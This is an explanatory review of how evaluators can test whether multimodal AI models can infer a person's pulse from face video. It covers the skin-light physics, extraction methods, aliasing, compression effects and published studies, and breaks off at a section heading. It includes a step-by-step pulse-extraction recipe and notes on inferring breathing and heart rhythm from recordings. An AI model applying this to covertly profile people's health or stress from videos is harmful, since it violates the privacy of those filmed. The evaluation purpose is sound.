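# Detecting unintended inference abilities in multimodal models

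## What an unintended inference ability is

A company records a video call to get a transcript of what people said. The recording also captures each speaker's pulse, because every heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the facial skin, and blood absorbs light, so the colour of the cheeks and forehead changes slightly with each beat. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri et al., 2025) reports that this change is typically less than 1% of the light's intensity. Nobody on the call can see it, and the speaker cannot suppress it. Engineers call reading a pulse from such video remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) and have written dedicated software for it.

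People now also give recordings of this kind to multimodal models, which are AI models that take in more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, video or sound. They use these models to summarise meetings, describe photographs and answer questions about films. A general model may be able to read a pulse even if its developer never trained it to, and an evaluator would like to find that out before the developer releases it.

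### From pixels and sound to text

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that take images are usually built. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers (an embedding), and adjusts each list based on all the others. A small adapter converts the lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it can use both the numbers from the image and the text so far.

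Video with sound takes a few more processing steps. The typical system that *OmniScope* (2026) describes splits a video into frames and stretches of audio, sends each kind through its own encoder, and aligns the results by time. The language model then receives one long sequence in which sights and sounds from the same moment are grouped together. Some recent models have no separate visual encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) names Gemma 4 12B as one. An evaluator would look for an attribute in a different place inside such a model, but would ask the same questions about it.

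Developers do not choose each feature that the embeddings keep. Training adjusts the model to predict text better, so the embeddings tend to keep whatever in a picture or a voice helps with that prediction. Captions and web pages mention where a photograph comes from, how old somebody is and what illness they have. The training data is also far too large for anyone to inspect. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 40 million hours of audio paired with text for the audio encoder alone. Much smaller models can also learn information outside their task. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model built to predict eye colour from profile pictures that also comes to reveal ethnicity.

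An ability can also arise from general knowledge plus careful reading. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a forum comment about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Without special training in locating people, the model inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

This argument is weaker for the pulse. Text that accompanies a video seldom states the heart rate of the person on screen, so training does little to make the model retain the signal. A general model may well be unable to read a pulse, so this ability has to be measured.

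### What counts, and what does not

An incidental signal is information about a person that a recording contains even though it was made for another purpose. Examples include a caller's pulse in a video call, a person's home town in a street photograph, and a patient's race in an X-ray.

A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person whose disclosure can harm them, such as their health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lists many of these attributes as special categories. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* against treating any such list as complete, because details that are harmless separately can be sensitive in combination. For example, a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device in the same photograph may identify a person and their illness. Pulse data is somewhat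 similar. A single reading of 72 beats per minute harms nobody, but an irregular rhythm, or a rate that jumps at one question in an interview, may reveal a lot about the person.

An unintended inference ability is a model's capacity to infer an attribute that its developers did not train it to infer. "Unintended" refers to the developers' aims, so the term still applies when a user wants the inference, as when someone uploads a neighbour's photograph and asks about the neighbour's religion. The definition is less clear-cut for very large training sets, which may contain relevant data that no developer noticed, such as medical videos with pulse readings attached. An ability learned from such data still counts as unintended because nobody chose it.

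Inferring a fact differs from recalling a memorised one. A model that recognises a head of state and names their birthplace is repeating its training data, while a model that works out a stranger's home town from the shopfronts behind them is inferring it. Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, whereas inference can expose anyone whose data a user puts into the model. Deleting a person from the training set therefore protects against recall but does little against inference. To rule out recall, a convincing test of whether a model can infer a person's pulse from a video of their face needs new recordings, because researchers have published face videos with the measured pulses, and these may be in the training data.

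A purpose-built sensor is not an example of an unintended ability either. Sood (2026), in *Google wants your phone to track your heart rate by simply looking at you*, reports on a Google research system designed to estimate resting heart rate through a phone's front camera, which it does to within five beats per minute of a Fitbit wristband. This is evidence that ordinary cameras capture the pulse, but it does not show what a general model does with the same video.

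A guess from stereotype is the hardest explanation to rule out. Most resting adults have a pulse between about 60 and 90, so a model that answers "about 75" for everyone will usually be close, and one that gives a higher figure for a person in running clothes will seem even more accurate, though neither has read a pulse. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) found the same problem with tabular records, where several published attacks for extracting private attributes did no better than filling in the missing value from known correlations. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of vision-language models and optical illusions, altered the relevant evidence in the picture to see whether the answer changed, and many models gave the same answer. A model's statement about a person is an ungrounded inference if the input does not support it, even if the statement is true.

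### Four claims about one attribute

"The model can detect a pulse" could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning for the pulse | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The video contains the pulse | Some method recovers it from the file and agrees with a sensor on the body |
| Encoded | The model's internal numbers contain it | A probe, a small classifier that an evaluator trains on the embeddings while the model itself stays frozen, predicts it for people new to the probe |
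| Obtainable | The model can be brought to state it | Under strong elicitation the model's answers track the true pulse better than a guess would |
| Used | It affects outputs when nobody asks about it | Changing the pulse, and nothing else, changes the model's output on some other task |

Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of, by prompts, tools or further training.

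Evidence for one of the four does not make the next nearly certain, as the pulse example shows.

A video file can contain a clear pulse that is absent from the model's embeddings, because the model may sample too few frames to capture it. Recovering a rhythm requires more than two frames per cycle, so a pulse of 72 beats per minute, or 1.2 per second, requires more than 2.4 frames per second. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*. At that rate, a steady pulse of 72 produces the same pattern of colours as a pulse of 48 or 108, and no later processing can tell them apart from the rhythm. According to *OmniEncoder* (2026), Gemini and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni take in one or two video frames per second but process audio at 25 frames per second.

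However, this obstacle comes from a setting that can change. Google also offers an "agentic" mode in which the model selects parts of the video and adapts the frame rate to the prompt. A negative result at the default rate does not carry over to that mode, where the wording of a question could in principle determine whether the signal reaches the model.

Suppose the frames do arrive fast enough and a probe finds the pulse in the embeddings. The language model may still be unable to report it, because training may never have connected that pattern of numbers with the words "72 beats per minute". Similar gaps occur with far more familiar material. Liu and colleagues found that for 33.3% of their questions about artistic style, the information for the correct answer was in the language model but did not reach the output. A model may also not report a pulse because its developer trained it to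 decline questions about health.

What a test result means depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries to draw out the ability. Further training on a few thousand videos with known pulses might bring out an ability that was already there or create a new one, and the evaluator can't tell which from the final score alone. A model that can run code could also apply ordinary rPPG software to the file and state the pulse correctly without having encoded it. That distinction doesn't matter to the person whose pulse is reported, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants to remove the ability.

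A model that gives a speaker's correct pulse when asked may not use that information in other tasks. For example, it may write the same summary of a meeting whether the speaker's heart beats 60 times a minute or 110. Nor does an answer reliably show what information produced it. In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced which parts of an image drive a model's answers and found that influential parts often lay outside the region in question. A model might also refuse every question about heart rate and yet describe speakers with a fast pulse as nervous, so a refusal is not evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute.

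### How to read the numbers

Four measures recur in this field, and each can flatter a system.

For yes-or-no attributes, AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two people with an irregular heartbeat receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without one receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the classifier orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC does not depend on how common the condition is, but the harm from errors does. If 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, a classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else will flag 8 people correctly and 198 incorrectly.

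MAE (mean absolute error) applies to quantities, such as pulse in beats per minute. Suppose five callers have true pulses of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90, and a system estimates 62, 67, 75, 84 and 84. The errors are 2, 3, 0, 4 and 6, so the MAE is 3. MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) expresses each error as a percentage of the true value before averaging, and is about 3.9% here. MAPE is more informative when pulses vary widely, since an error of 6 beats is 10% of a pulse of 60 but only 5% of a pulse of 120. Both measures need a baseline, because a method that ignores the video can still seem fairly accurate. For example, answering 75 for all five callers gives an MAE of 8 and a MAPE of about 11%.

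Coverage is the share of inputs that a system answers rather than declines. If the system above declines to answer for the callers at 80 and 90, its coverage drops to 60% and its MAE improves from 3 to about 1.7, even though it is no better at reading a pulse. This matters particularly for models that often refuse questions about people, because an error rate calculated only from their answers may reflect the easy cases.

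### Who is affected

The people at risk are mostly those who appear in the recordings, such as the other person on a video call, an applicant in a recorded interview or a passer-by, rather than the model's users. *rPPG-Toolbox* (2022), which accompanies a set of open software tools for reading pulses, warns of covert measurement and of "physiological profiling" in policing, job interviews and public services, where someone may interpret a fast pulse as a sign of guilt or deceit. This can harm people even if the reading is wrong. *Federated Remote Physiological Measurement with Imperfect Data* (2022) notes that such sensing could easily be added to Zoom or Teams, and raises the still difficult question of what should happen when an analysis for another purpose reveals a health condition.

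A general model makes these inferences cheaper because nobody has to build a specialised tool first. Staab and colleagues estimated that inferring personal attributes from text with a model costs a hundredth as much as using human labellers. A great many recordings already exist, and the people in them cannot withdraw them.

Before release, a developer can lower the frame rate, change the training or withhold a feature. Once the weights are public, anyone can train a probe on them or remove a refusal by further training. The choice of remedy also depends on which claim holds. Teaching a model to decline questions about heart rate makes it harder for users to obtain a person's pulse, but it may not stop a model that already uses the pulse when it rates a job interview from doing so.

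## How a face video carries a pulse

The claim that the pulse is present in the video has the most evidence of the four. Engineers have recovered pulses from ordinary face videos since 2008, and they know fairly well where the signal comes from, how to extract it and what destroys it. An evaluator can use that knowledge to work out when a general model has any chance of reading a pulse.

### Blood, light and skin

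A heartbeat changes the colour of the skin because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, absorbs more light than the tissue around it. Cameras record red, green and blue, and the effect is usually clearest in green because haemoglobin absorbs green light better than red, and green light reaches deeper into the skin than blue.

Verkruysse, Svaasand and Nelson (2008), in *Remote plethysmographic imaging using ambient light*, showed that this works without a special lamp and with cameras costing under $200. Their volunteers kept still one or two metres from the camera, usually in daylight mixed with fluorescent room light. The pulse measured from the video closely matched the reading from a commercial pressure cuff. As one volunteer sat recovering from 50 knee bends, the pulse measured from the video fell from 1.7 to 1.1 beats per second. With a telephoto lens, the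 researchers could still identify the pulse from 11 metres.

Each heartbeat also moves the head a little, so a rhythm on the face might come from motion rather than blood. Verkruysse and colleagues checked this by shrinking the patch of forehead they measured. Motion would produce a signal mainly at the edges of the patch, where darker features move in and out, so a smaller patch should have shown a stronger rhythm. Instead, a single pixel showed the same pulse strength as the whole patch, with more noise. On the neck, however, the skin over the carotid artery and the hair next to it visibly moved with each beat. *iPhys* (2019), a toolbox for camera-based measurement, treats these tiny body movements as a separate source of the pulse signal. Removing every colour change from a video could therefore still leave some of the pulse in it.

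Researchers have also disagreed about what happens inside the skin. The signal is strongest in green light, which seemed too shallow to reach the pulsing arterioles (the smallest arteries). A rival theory held that larger arteries squeeze the surrounding tissue with each beat, changing how densely the capillaries are packed. Moço, Stuijk and de Haan (2018), in *New insights into the origin of remote PPG signals*, tested the blood-volume explanation by pressing on people's finger pads to block the upper vessels. Among the 15 people with usable signals, pressing cut the green signal relative to red by a factor of about four, while the ratio of infrared to red hardly changed. Their simulations also suggested that only a small fraction of the returning light has to meet an arteriole to produce the signal. These results are good support for the blood-volume explanation. The dispute matters more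 for measuring blood oxygen than for measuring pulse, since both theories predict a change at the heart rate.

### The reflection model

Engineers summarise what a camera sees on a patch of skin in an equation. One common form is:

C(t) = I(t) × [s(t) + d + u·p(t)] + n(t)

- C(t) is the colour that the camera records at time t, as three numbers for red, green and blue.
- I(t) is the strength of the light on the skin. It changes when a lamp flickers or the head turns.
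- s(t) is light that bounces off the surface without entering the skin, such as the shine on a forehead. It has the colour of the lamp and changes with movement.
- d is the steady colour of the skin itself, from light that has entered it and come out again.
- p(t) is the pulse wave, and u gives the amount by which it changes each colour.
- n(t) is camera noise.

A small turn of the head can change I(t) or s(t) by far more than the pulse term u·p(t). An extraction method can separate the pulse from these larger changes because the pulse affects the three colours in different proportions than they do. Melanin also absorbs some of the light, which is one reason errors differ with skin tone.

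### From pixels to beats per minute

In *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation*, Poh, McDuff and Picard (2010) automated the measurement with a basic webcam. Their software tracked the face and treated the red, green and blue signals as three mixtures of the same hidden sources, such as the pulse and movement. It then used a statistical method, independent component analysis (ICA), to find the sources that were most independent of one another. The results agreed well with those from a finger sensor even when people moved, and the software could measure three people at once.

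Unlike ICA, later methods use knowledge of how skin reflects light. A widely used example is POS ("plane orthogonal to skin"), which Wenjin Wang and colleagues published in 2017.

1. **Find the skin.** A face detector locates the face, and the software selects skin pixels, for example on the forehead and cheeks.
2. **Average the pixels.** Each frame gives one average value each for red, green and blue. An 8-second clip at 30 frames per second gives 240 such triples.
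3. **Normalise.** The software divides each colour by its own average over a window of about a second and a half, so that every change becomes a percentage.
4. **Project.** It forms two combinations of the normalised colours, S1 = G − B and S2 = G + B − 2R, and adds them as S1 + α·S2. The weight α is the standard deviation of S1 divided by that of S2.
5. **Filter.** It discards changes that are too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, keeping for example 40 to 180 cycles per minute.
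6. **Find the peak.** A Fourier transform splits the remaining signal into frequencies, and the strongest one is the estimated pulse.

The projection does most of the work against light and motion. Suppose that a patch of skin has average values of 180 for red, 120 for green and 100 for blue. A lamp becomes 2% brighter, a turn of the head adds one unit of white shine to each colour, and a heartbeat darkens the skin slightly. The changes, in per cent, are:

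| Cause | Red | Green | Blue | S1 | S2 | S1 + 0.23·S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter lamp | +2.00 | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White shine | +0.56 | +0.83 | +1.00 | −0.17 | +0.72 | 0 |
| Heartbeat | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.34 |

Changes in the lamp's brightness cancel in both combinations because they change all three colours by the same percentage. Shine pushes S1 and S2 in opposite directions, while the heartbeat pushes them in the same direction. If shine dominates the recording, α is near 0.17/0.72, or 0.23, which cancels the shine and keeps the pulse. CHROM, an earlier method, uses the same idea but derives different weights from an assumed standard skin colour.

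The cancellation is only partial when shine and pulse are about equally strong, or when the light is coloured, as it is from a computer screen. The filter does not help if the leftover motion is rhythmic. Someone nodding to music at 100 beats per minute produces a peak at the same frequency as a pulse of 100.

### How averaging reveals a change smaller than one step

Ordinary video stores each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the colour change caused by the pulse can be smaller than one step on that scale. Verkruysse and colleagues measured a typical change of about 0.75 steps in green in normal facial skin, which they converted to a 1% relative change in reflected light, for example from 20% to 20.2%. In a port-wine stain, a birthmark with abnormal capillaries, the change was about 0.25 steps.

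If the weaker pulse moves the true green value between 120.05 and 120.30, a camera without any noise would round both to 120 and lose the pulse. A real camera adds random noise to each pixel. If that noise has a standard deviation of two steps, the stored values scatter widely around 120, and slightly more of them land on the higher numbers when the true value is 120.30. No single pixel shows this, because its noise is eight times the size of the pulse. But averaging pixels divides the random noise by the square root of the number of pixels. Over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the noise falls to 2/√10,000, or 0.02 steps, which makes the pulse about 12 times larger than the noise.

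The size of the face matters for the same reason. If a meeting recording shows 25 people in a grid, each face has a twenty-fifth of the pixels, so the noise in its average is five times higher. The pulse in this example would then be only 2.5 times larger than the noise in each frame, though the Fourier transform recovers some of the loss by combining many frames. Averaging reduces only noise that differs from pixel to pixel, so a flickering lamp affects the average as much as it affects a single pixel.

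### What learned networks changed

Since about 2018, many researchers have replaced the fixed projection with neural networks. They train a network on face videos recorded alongside readings from a finger or chest sensor, and it learns which skin areas, colours and patterns over time best predict the measured pulse. Convolutional networks such as PhysNet apply small learned filters across neighbouring pixels and frames, while transformers can compare frames that are further apart.

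*PhysAgent* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors of several generations of methods on the same public datasets. On one of them, UBFC-rPPG, the mean absolute error is 19.7 beats per minute for the green channel alone, 16.0 for ICA, 4.1 for POS and 0.6 for PhysNet, a neural network. PhysNet's advantage depends partly on having trained on similar recordings. On another dataset, PURE, its error is 0.9 after training on PURE itself but 7.7 after training only on other datasets. POS, which needs no training, has an error of 3.7 on PURE.

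### Clip length and frame rate

A Fourier transform of a clip that lasts T seconds has frequencies spaced 1/T Hz (cycles per second) apart, which is 7.5 beats per minute for an 8-second clip. The available values near a pulse of 72 are 67.5 and 75, so picking the strongest gives an error of at least 3. Software can interpolate between them, and Verkruysse and colleagues did so by adding zeros to both ends of the signal before the transform. This works well for one clean peak, but it does not separate a pulse of 72 from a head movement at 68, because the two differ by only about half a cycle over 8 seconds. A 30-second clip has a spacing of 2 beats per minute, but the pulse may change over that time, which blurs the peak.

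If the frame rate is too low, a fast rhythm appears as a slower one, as when a wheel in a film seems to turn slowly backwards. This is called aliasing. A pulse of 72 beats per minute is 1.2 Hz. At one frame per second, the heart completes one full beat and a fifth of the next between frames. The frames show only the extra fifth, so the skin colour seems to change at 0.2 cycles per second, or 12 per minute. At two frames per second, the apparent rhythm is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 Hz, or 48 per minute.

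| True pulse | Apparent rhythm at 1 frame per second | At 2 frames per second | At 30 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| 72 | 12 | 48 | 72 |
| 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 108 | 12 | 12 | 108 |

A low frame rate is a weaker safeguard than it first seems, because an apparent rhythm of 12 still rules out most pulses. If an observer already knows that the person's pulse is between 60 and 90, each apparent rhythm at one frame per second matches exactly one pulse, and 12 can only mean 72. In practice this would be hard to exploit. People sitting at a computer breathe at about 9 to 24 cycles per minute, according to Pradeep, Millwood and colleagues in *Integrating Physiological Signals in Multimodal Large Language Models*, and pulses from 69 to 84 would appear in exactly that range. Slow changes in posture and lighting fall there too, and an 8-second clip would contain only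 eight frames.

How the software reduces the frame rate also matters. Keeping one frame in 30 preserves the full strength of the colour change but makes its rhythm appear wrong. Blending all 30 frames into one would leave only about 16% of the colour change from a pulse of 72 beats per minute, because the bright and dark phases mostly cancel.

Some models limit the total number of frames rather than the rate. Pradeep and colleagues used MiniGPT4-video, which in their set-up accepts at most 90 images per clip. Spread evenly over 10 seconds, that is nine frames per second, which is more than enough to capture a pulse. Over five minutes, it is one frame every 3.3 seconds. A pulse of 72 beats per minute needs more than 2.4 frames per second, so the clip can be no longer than about 37 seconds. A model of this kind might receive too few frames to capture the pulse from an hour-long meeting, but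 enough if a user uploads a short extract.

### What compression and resizing remove

Nearly all shared video is compressed because raw video is very large. Compression programs save space by discarding differences that viewers would not notice, and the pulse signal in a video consists of such differences. *The Impact of Video Compression on Remote Cardiac Pulse Measurement* (McDuff, Blackford and Estepp, 2017) describes how three common compression steps can each damage that signal.

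Chroma subsampling stores brightness for every pixel but colour for only one pixel in four, and the pulse is mostly a colour change. Compression within a frame divides the picture into blocks and removes fine detail from each. On smooth skin, this can give a whole block the same value, which removes the small differences between pixels that averaging relies on. Compression between frames stores some frames only as changes from their neighbours. If the change in a cheek is too small to be worth storing, the program in effect copies the cheek from one frame to the next, and the pulse signal there is lost.

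To measure the damage, McDuff and colleagues recorded 25 people without compression, then compressed the videos at many strengths and extracted the pulse with ICA. In one task people sat still. In the other they turned their heads once a second. The setting for compression strength runs from 0 to 51, and most people who encode video for viewing choose between 18 and 28. These are some of the results for x264, a program that produces the common H.264 format:

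| Compression setting | Bit rate, sitting still (Mb/s) | Pulse error, sitting still | Pulse error, turning heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 1.78 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.71 | 4.02 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 3.35 | 8.66 |
| 24 | 0.11 | 4.38 | 8.31 |
| 30 | 0.078 | 7.01 | 10.6 |
| 42 | 0.050 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

When people sat still, a video file compressed more than a thousandfold still gave a usable pulse, but when they turned their heads, even the lightest compression more than tripled the error. Errors around 10 are no better than one might get by guessing the same plausible pulse for everyone. An evaluator who tests a model only on still faces would miss much of what compression does to ordinary recordings.

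Studies disagree about how much video data is needed to recover a pulse, and no single bit rate marks the point where it is lost. *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* (2024) reviews one study that found a reasonable signal only at 10 Mb/s or more, and another that found compression between frames more harmful than compression within frames or chroma subsampling. But in *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020), cutting the bit rate from 26 to 0.26 Mb/s added only about 0.3 beats per minute to the error on the PURE dataset. The disagreement is probably due in part to different measures, since the 10 Mb/s figure refers to the quality of the whole signal, while estimating heart rate requires only one peak that stands out from the rest. PURE's well-lit indoor recordings may also contribute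 to the difference.

Whether a pulse can be recovered also depends on the extraction method. *Camera Measurement of Physiological Vital Signs* (2021), a survey, notes that networks trained on compressed videos can learn to ignore or undo some of the damage. So if POS fails on a compressed file, a better method may still succeed. But most methods return a number even when there is no pulse to find, so a result doesn't show that the video carries one. *A Study of Resolution-Aware Video Compression for Remote Photoplethysmography* compared five methods and four compression formats. Heavy compression made the three colour signals rise and fall almost identically, and ICA failed to produce any estimate for about 4% of the sequences. The other four methods always produced an estimate, but they also became less accurate.

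Resizing does less harm than compression, at least down to a point. McDuff and colleagues cite earlier work in which halving the video's width and height, or reducing the frame rate from 120 to 30 frames per second, made little difference to pulse accuracy. Zhou and colleagues followed common practice in the field and shrank each face to 72 by 72 pixels, which left about 5,000 pixels to average, and could still measure its pulse. However, one study in the 2024 review found that compression did more damage at lower resolutions. A model that shrinks each frame of a group meeting to one small image would have far fewer pixels per face.

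Researchers also choose formats that preserve the pulse signal when they publish data. *RhythmNet* (2019) compared five compression formats and several picture sizes for distributing its 1.05 terabytes of face video, and chose two-thirds size with MJPG, which compresses every frame separately. This is sensible for a research dataset, but a test on such data may overstate what a model could read from a video downloaded from a messaging app.

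### What else the signal supports

A good recording contains other signals besides the heart rate, and breathing is the easiest of them to recover. Verkruysse and colleagues saw it in the skin colour, sometimes more clearly in red or blue than in green, and could track the change when a volunteer deliberately breathed faster. Breathing also moves the chest and shoulders. It is slow enough to measure at frame rates too low for the pulse. One frame per second is enough for any rhythm below 30 cycles per minute, so a developer who relies on a low frame rate to hide a person's pulse may leave their breathing readable.

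Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between successive beats. Measuring it requires the time of each beat rather than an average rate, and in a resting adult the differences are often only tens of milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart. *Video pulse rate variability analysis in stationary and motion conditions* (Melchor Rodríguez and Ramos-Castro, 2018) therefore examined the effect of the low frame rates of commercial cameras before measuring variability from video. Interpolating between frames recovers some of the precision, but compression and movement can also shift the apparent time of a beat. One band of variability that researchers link to mental effort has cycles of up to 25 seconds, so a short clip cannot show it reliably.

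An irregular rhythm can involve much larger differences between beats, which makes it easier to detect in principle, but the usual last step of the classical method discards those differences. A heart that beats every 0.83 seconds and one that alternates between intervals of 0.6 and 1.06 seconds both average about 72 beats per minute, so only the sequence of intervals distinguishes them. The video shows when blood arrived in the skin, not the heart's electrical activity, so a doctor would still need an electrocardiogram to confirm a diagnosis such as atrial fibrillation. Stress is even harder to infer, because exercise, caffeine, illness and fear can all raise a pulse, and changes in the colour of the skin don't show which of them did.

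### The limit that input processing sets

A model cannot recover a difference that its input no longer contains. If two videos show different pulses but become identical after compression, resizing and frame selection, any model must treat them alike. Information theory gives a general version, the data-processing inequality:

I(pulse; answer) ≤ I(pulse; processed input) ≤ I(pulse; original file)

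Here I(x; y) is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing y reduces uncertainty about x. Each step can keep or lose information about the pulse but cannot add any. The inequality holds for a model of any size, as long as the processed input is the only thing that connects the answer to the person, which is not the case if the model can open the original file with its own tools. Information about the pulse also includes a heart rate visible on someone's smartwatch, which the processed input can contain even at one frame per second.

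A developer can check the limit by saving the frames exactly as the model receives them and running both POS and a trained network on them. If either recovers the pulse, the signal reached the model, and any failure by the model to report it has another cause. If both fail, the signal is probably gone, although a better method might still find it.

Outside evaluators often cannot see the processed frames, but they could upload a video of a plain square that visibly brightens and darkens 72 times a minute and ask the model for the rate. An answer of 72 would suggest that the model receives frames often enough to capture a pulse, if the sound, file name and prompt do not reveal the rate. An answer of 12 would point to one frame per second, and an answer of 48 to two.

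## Whether general multimodal models can read the pulse

An ordinary face video can contain a clear pulse signal, and a model that receives enough of its frames could in principle recover it, but it is much less certain that any general model does. No published test seems to have given a current general model new face videos and compared its answers with readings from a sensor on the body. The existing evidence comes from an older model, from systems that attach a purpose-built pulse network to a language model, and from tests that supply the pulse as a graph or a list of numbers. It suggests that the best current models can find a heart rate in a clean waveform fairly well. It is still unclear whether they can extract that waveform from a video unaided, though a model that can run code may be able to use code to extract it.

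### Directly from the video

In 2024, Lu, Niu and colleagues, in *GPT as Psychologist?*, tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that took text and still images, on a range of tasks about people's faces. They write that it could not read long videos or detect subtle colour changes, but they give no measurements to support this. They report no set of face videos, no heart rates from the model and no error figures.

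In the paper's other tests, GPT-4V was good at naming which facial muscles were active in a picture. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 67.3%, slightly above the best specialised method in the comparison. But it failed on micro-expressions, facial movements that last between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. It could not tell the frames apart, and when the researchers amplified the difference, it treated the image as blurry. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which calls GPT-4V precise at detecting micro-expressions. The colour change from a heartbeat is even fainter, so a model that misses micro-expressions would probably miss that too. However, GPT-4V is several generations old, and its failure on a few still images is weak evidence about models that now take in video directly.

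Pradeep and colleagues make a broader claim, that a model that learns from video by predicting text does not extract the pulse, even after further training. They fine-tuned MiniGPT4-video, an open model, on 7,879 webcam clips of students with labels for how engaged each student was. They also ran a pulse network called RhythmFormer on the same clips, turned its output into a picture and gave the model that picture along with the frames. Each row of the picture repeats the pulse signal, shifted by one sample. A signal of 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, for example, gives the rows (0, 1, 0, −1), (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, −1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), so a regular heartbeat appears as slanting stripes. The picture made the model considerably better at judging engagement:

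| Input to the fine-tuned model | Accuracy on four levels of engagement |
|---|---|
| Video frames only | 78.1% |
| Frames and the unfiltered pulse signal | 80.0% |
| Frames and the signal filtered to heart-rate frequencies | 85.3% |
| Frames and signals filtered to heart-rate and breathing frequencies | 89.2% |

They reason that the pulse was already in the video, so if adding it explicitly helps this much, the model cannot have been extracting it from the frames. This is indirect evidence, because nobody asked the model for a heart rate. The model learned only from engagement labels, and it could have encoded the pulse without connecting it to engagement.

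The table also gives reason to doubt the inference. Filtering a signal cannot add information about the pulse, yet the filtered version raised accuracy by five points more than the unfiltered one. The model evidently benefits from getting the same information in a more convenient form, so it might have roughly extracted the pulse from the frames and still gained from a cleaner copy.

The two set-ups also differ in how much video the model received. The model without a pulse picture received 90 video frames, while the model with one received 45 frames and 45 copies of the picture. It is also unclear whether the heart rate caused the improvement. On a dataset of people who either rested in silence or did a stressful speaking or arithmetic task, a pulse signal from a wristband gave 80.5% accuracy and the unfiltered camera signal gave 82.5%. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the camera may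 capture physiological information that the wristband does not. A simpler possibility is that the camera signal also contains head movement, which would help to distinguish a person who is speaking from one who is silent. The dataset has only 130 clips, so the difference is three clips at most and might be due to chance.

The claim may still be true. MiniGPT4-video encodes each frame separately, so the language model could detect the pulse only if every frame's embedding preserved the average skin colour to within a fraction of a percent. Ordinary image training does little to preserve such precision, because making a cheek half a percent darker doesn't change what the image shows. The wristband dataset includes each person's measured pulse, so a simple direct check would have been to fine-tune the same model to state the heart rate and test it on people who were not in the training clips.

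### With a pulse network attached

Two recent systems that combine camera-based pulse measurement with a language model have low reported errors. In both, a network trained for that purpose detects the pulse, so the low errors are not evidence that language models have learned to see one.

*PhysLLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with PhysNet, the pulse network from the previous section, and keeps its weights fixed. PhysNet turns the face video into a pulse wave and a set of visual features. Further modules smooth the wave and convert the wave and the features into a form that a language model can process. The language model also receives a description of the task, statistics about PhysNet's wave, and a description of the lighting and the face, which a vision-language model called LLaVA writes from the central frame. The language model then produces a corrected pulse wave, and training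 brings this wave closer to the reading from a contact sensor.

LLaVA, the only general vision model in this design, gets a single still frame, which cannot show a rhythm. The language model receives no images of the face. Xie and colleagues normally use a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they also tried BERT and GPT-2, text-only models from 2018 and 2019 with less than a tenth as many parameters. On the UBFC-rPPG dataset, the mean absolute error was 0.21 beats per minute with DeepSeek and 0.19 with either of the older models. PhysNet on its own had an error of 2.95, so the later stages seem to clean up the signal. That baseline may be weak, though, since Yang and colleagues list an error of 0.6 for PhysNet on the same dataset.

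It is also hard to tell how much the language training contributes. Xie and colleagues found larger errors when they replaced the language model with a network trained on time series, but their paper reports an increase from 0.92 to 3.22 beats per minute in a table and from 3.35 to 4.05 in the text.

PhysAgent, built by Yang and colleagues, uses a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge the results of several pulse networks. Each network produces a heart rate and a wave for the same clip. The model describes the movement, lighting and anything covering the face in a sample of the frames, then rates how far to trust each network under those conditions. It also generates arguments about the networks' disagreements and proposes which results to use. A conventional program groups heart rates within about 5 beats per minute of each other, checks the proposal, and combines results from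 one group only. In one clip, two networks gave 84.4 beats per minute and a third gave 56.3. The system chose 56.3, which matched the sensor.

The language model makes the system more accurate. When Yang and colleagues replaced all of its roles with fixed rules, the average error rose from 3.6 to 5.3 beats per minute. Substituting a stronger general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced the average error on a sample of clips. This doesn't mean that Gemini saw the pulse, because the final number comes from the networks' results, and the program never uses a number that the language model writes. Even if Qwen or Gemini could read a pulse from the frames, it would have no way to report it in this system.

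PhysLLM and PhysAgent are not evidence of an unintended ability, because their developers set out to measure heart rate and used networks trained on face videos paired with sensor readings. They still matter to an evaluator because anyone can connect such a network to a general model. The combined product can then report a pulse in conversation, even if a test of the general model alone found no ability to read one.

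### From a waveform instead of a face

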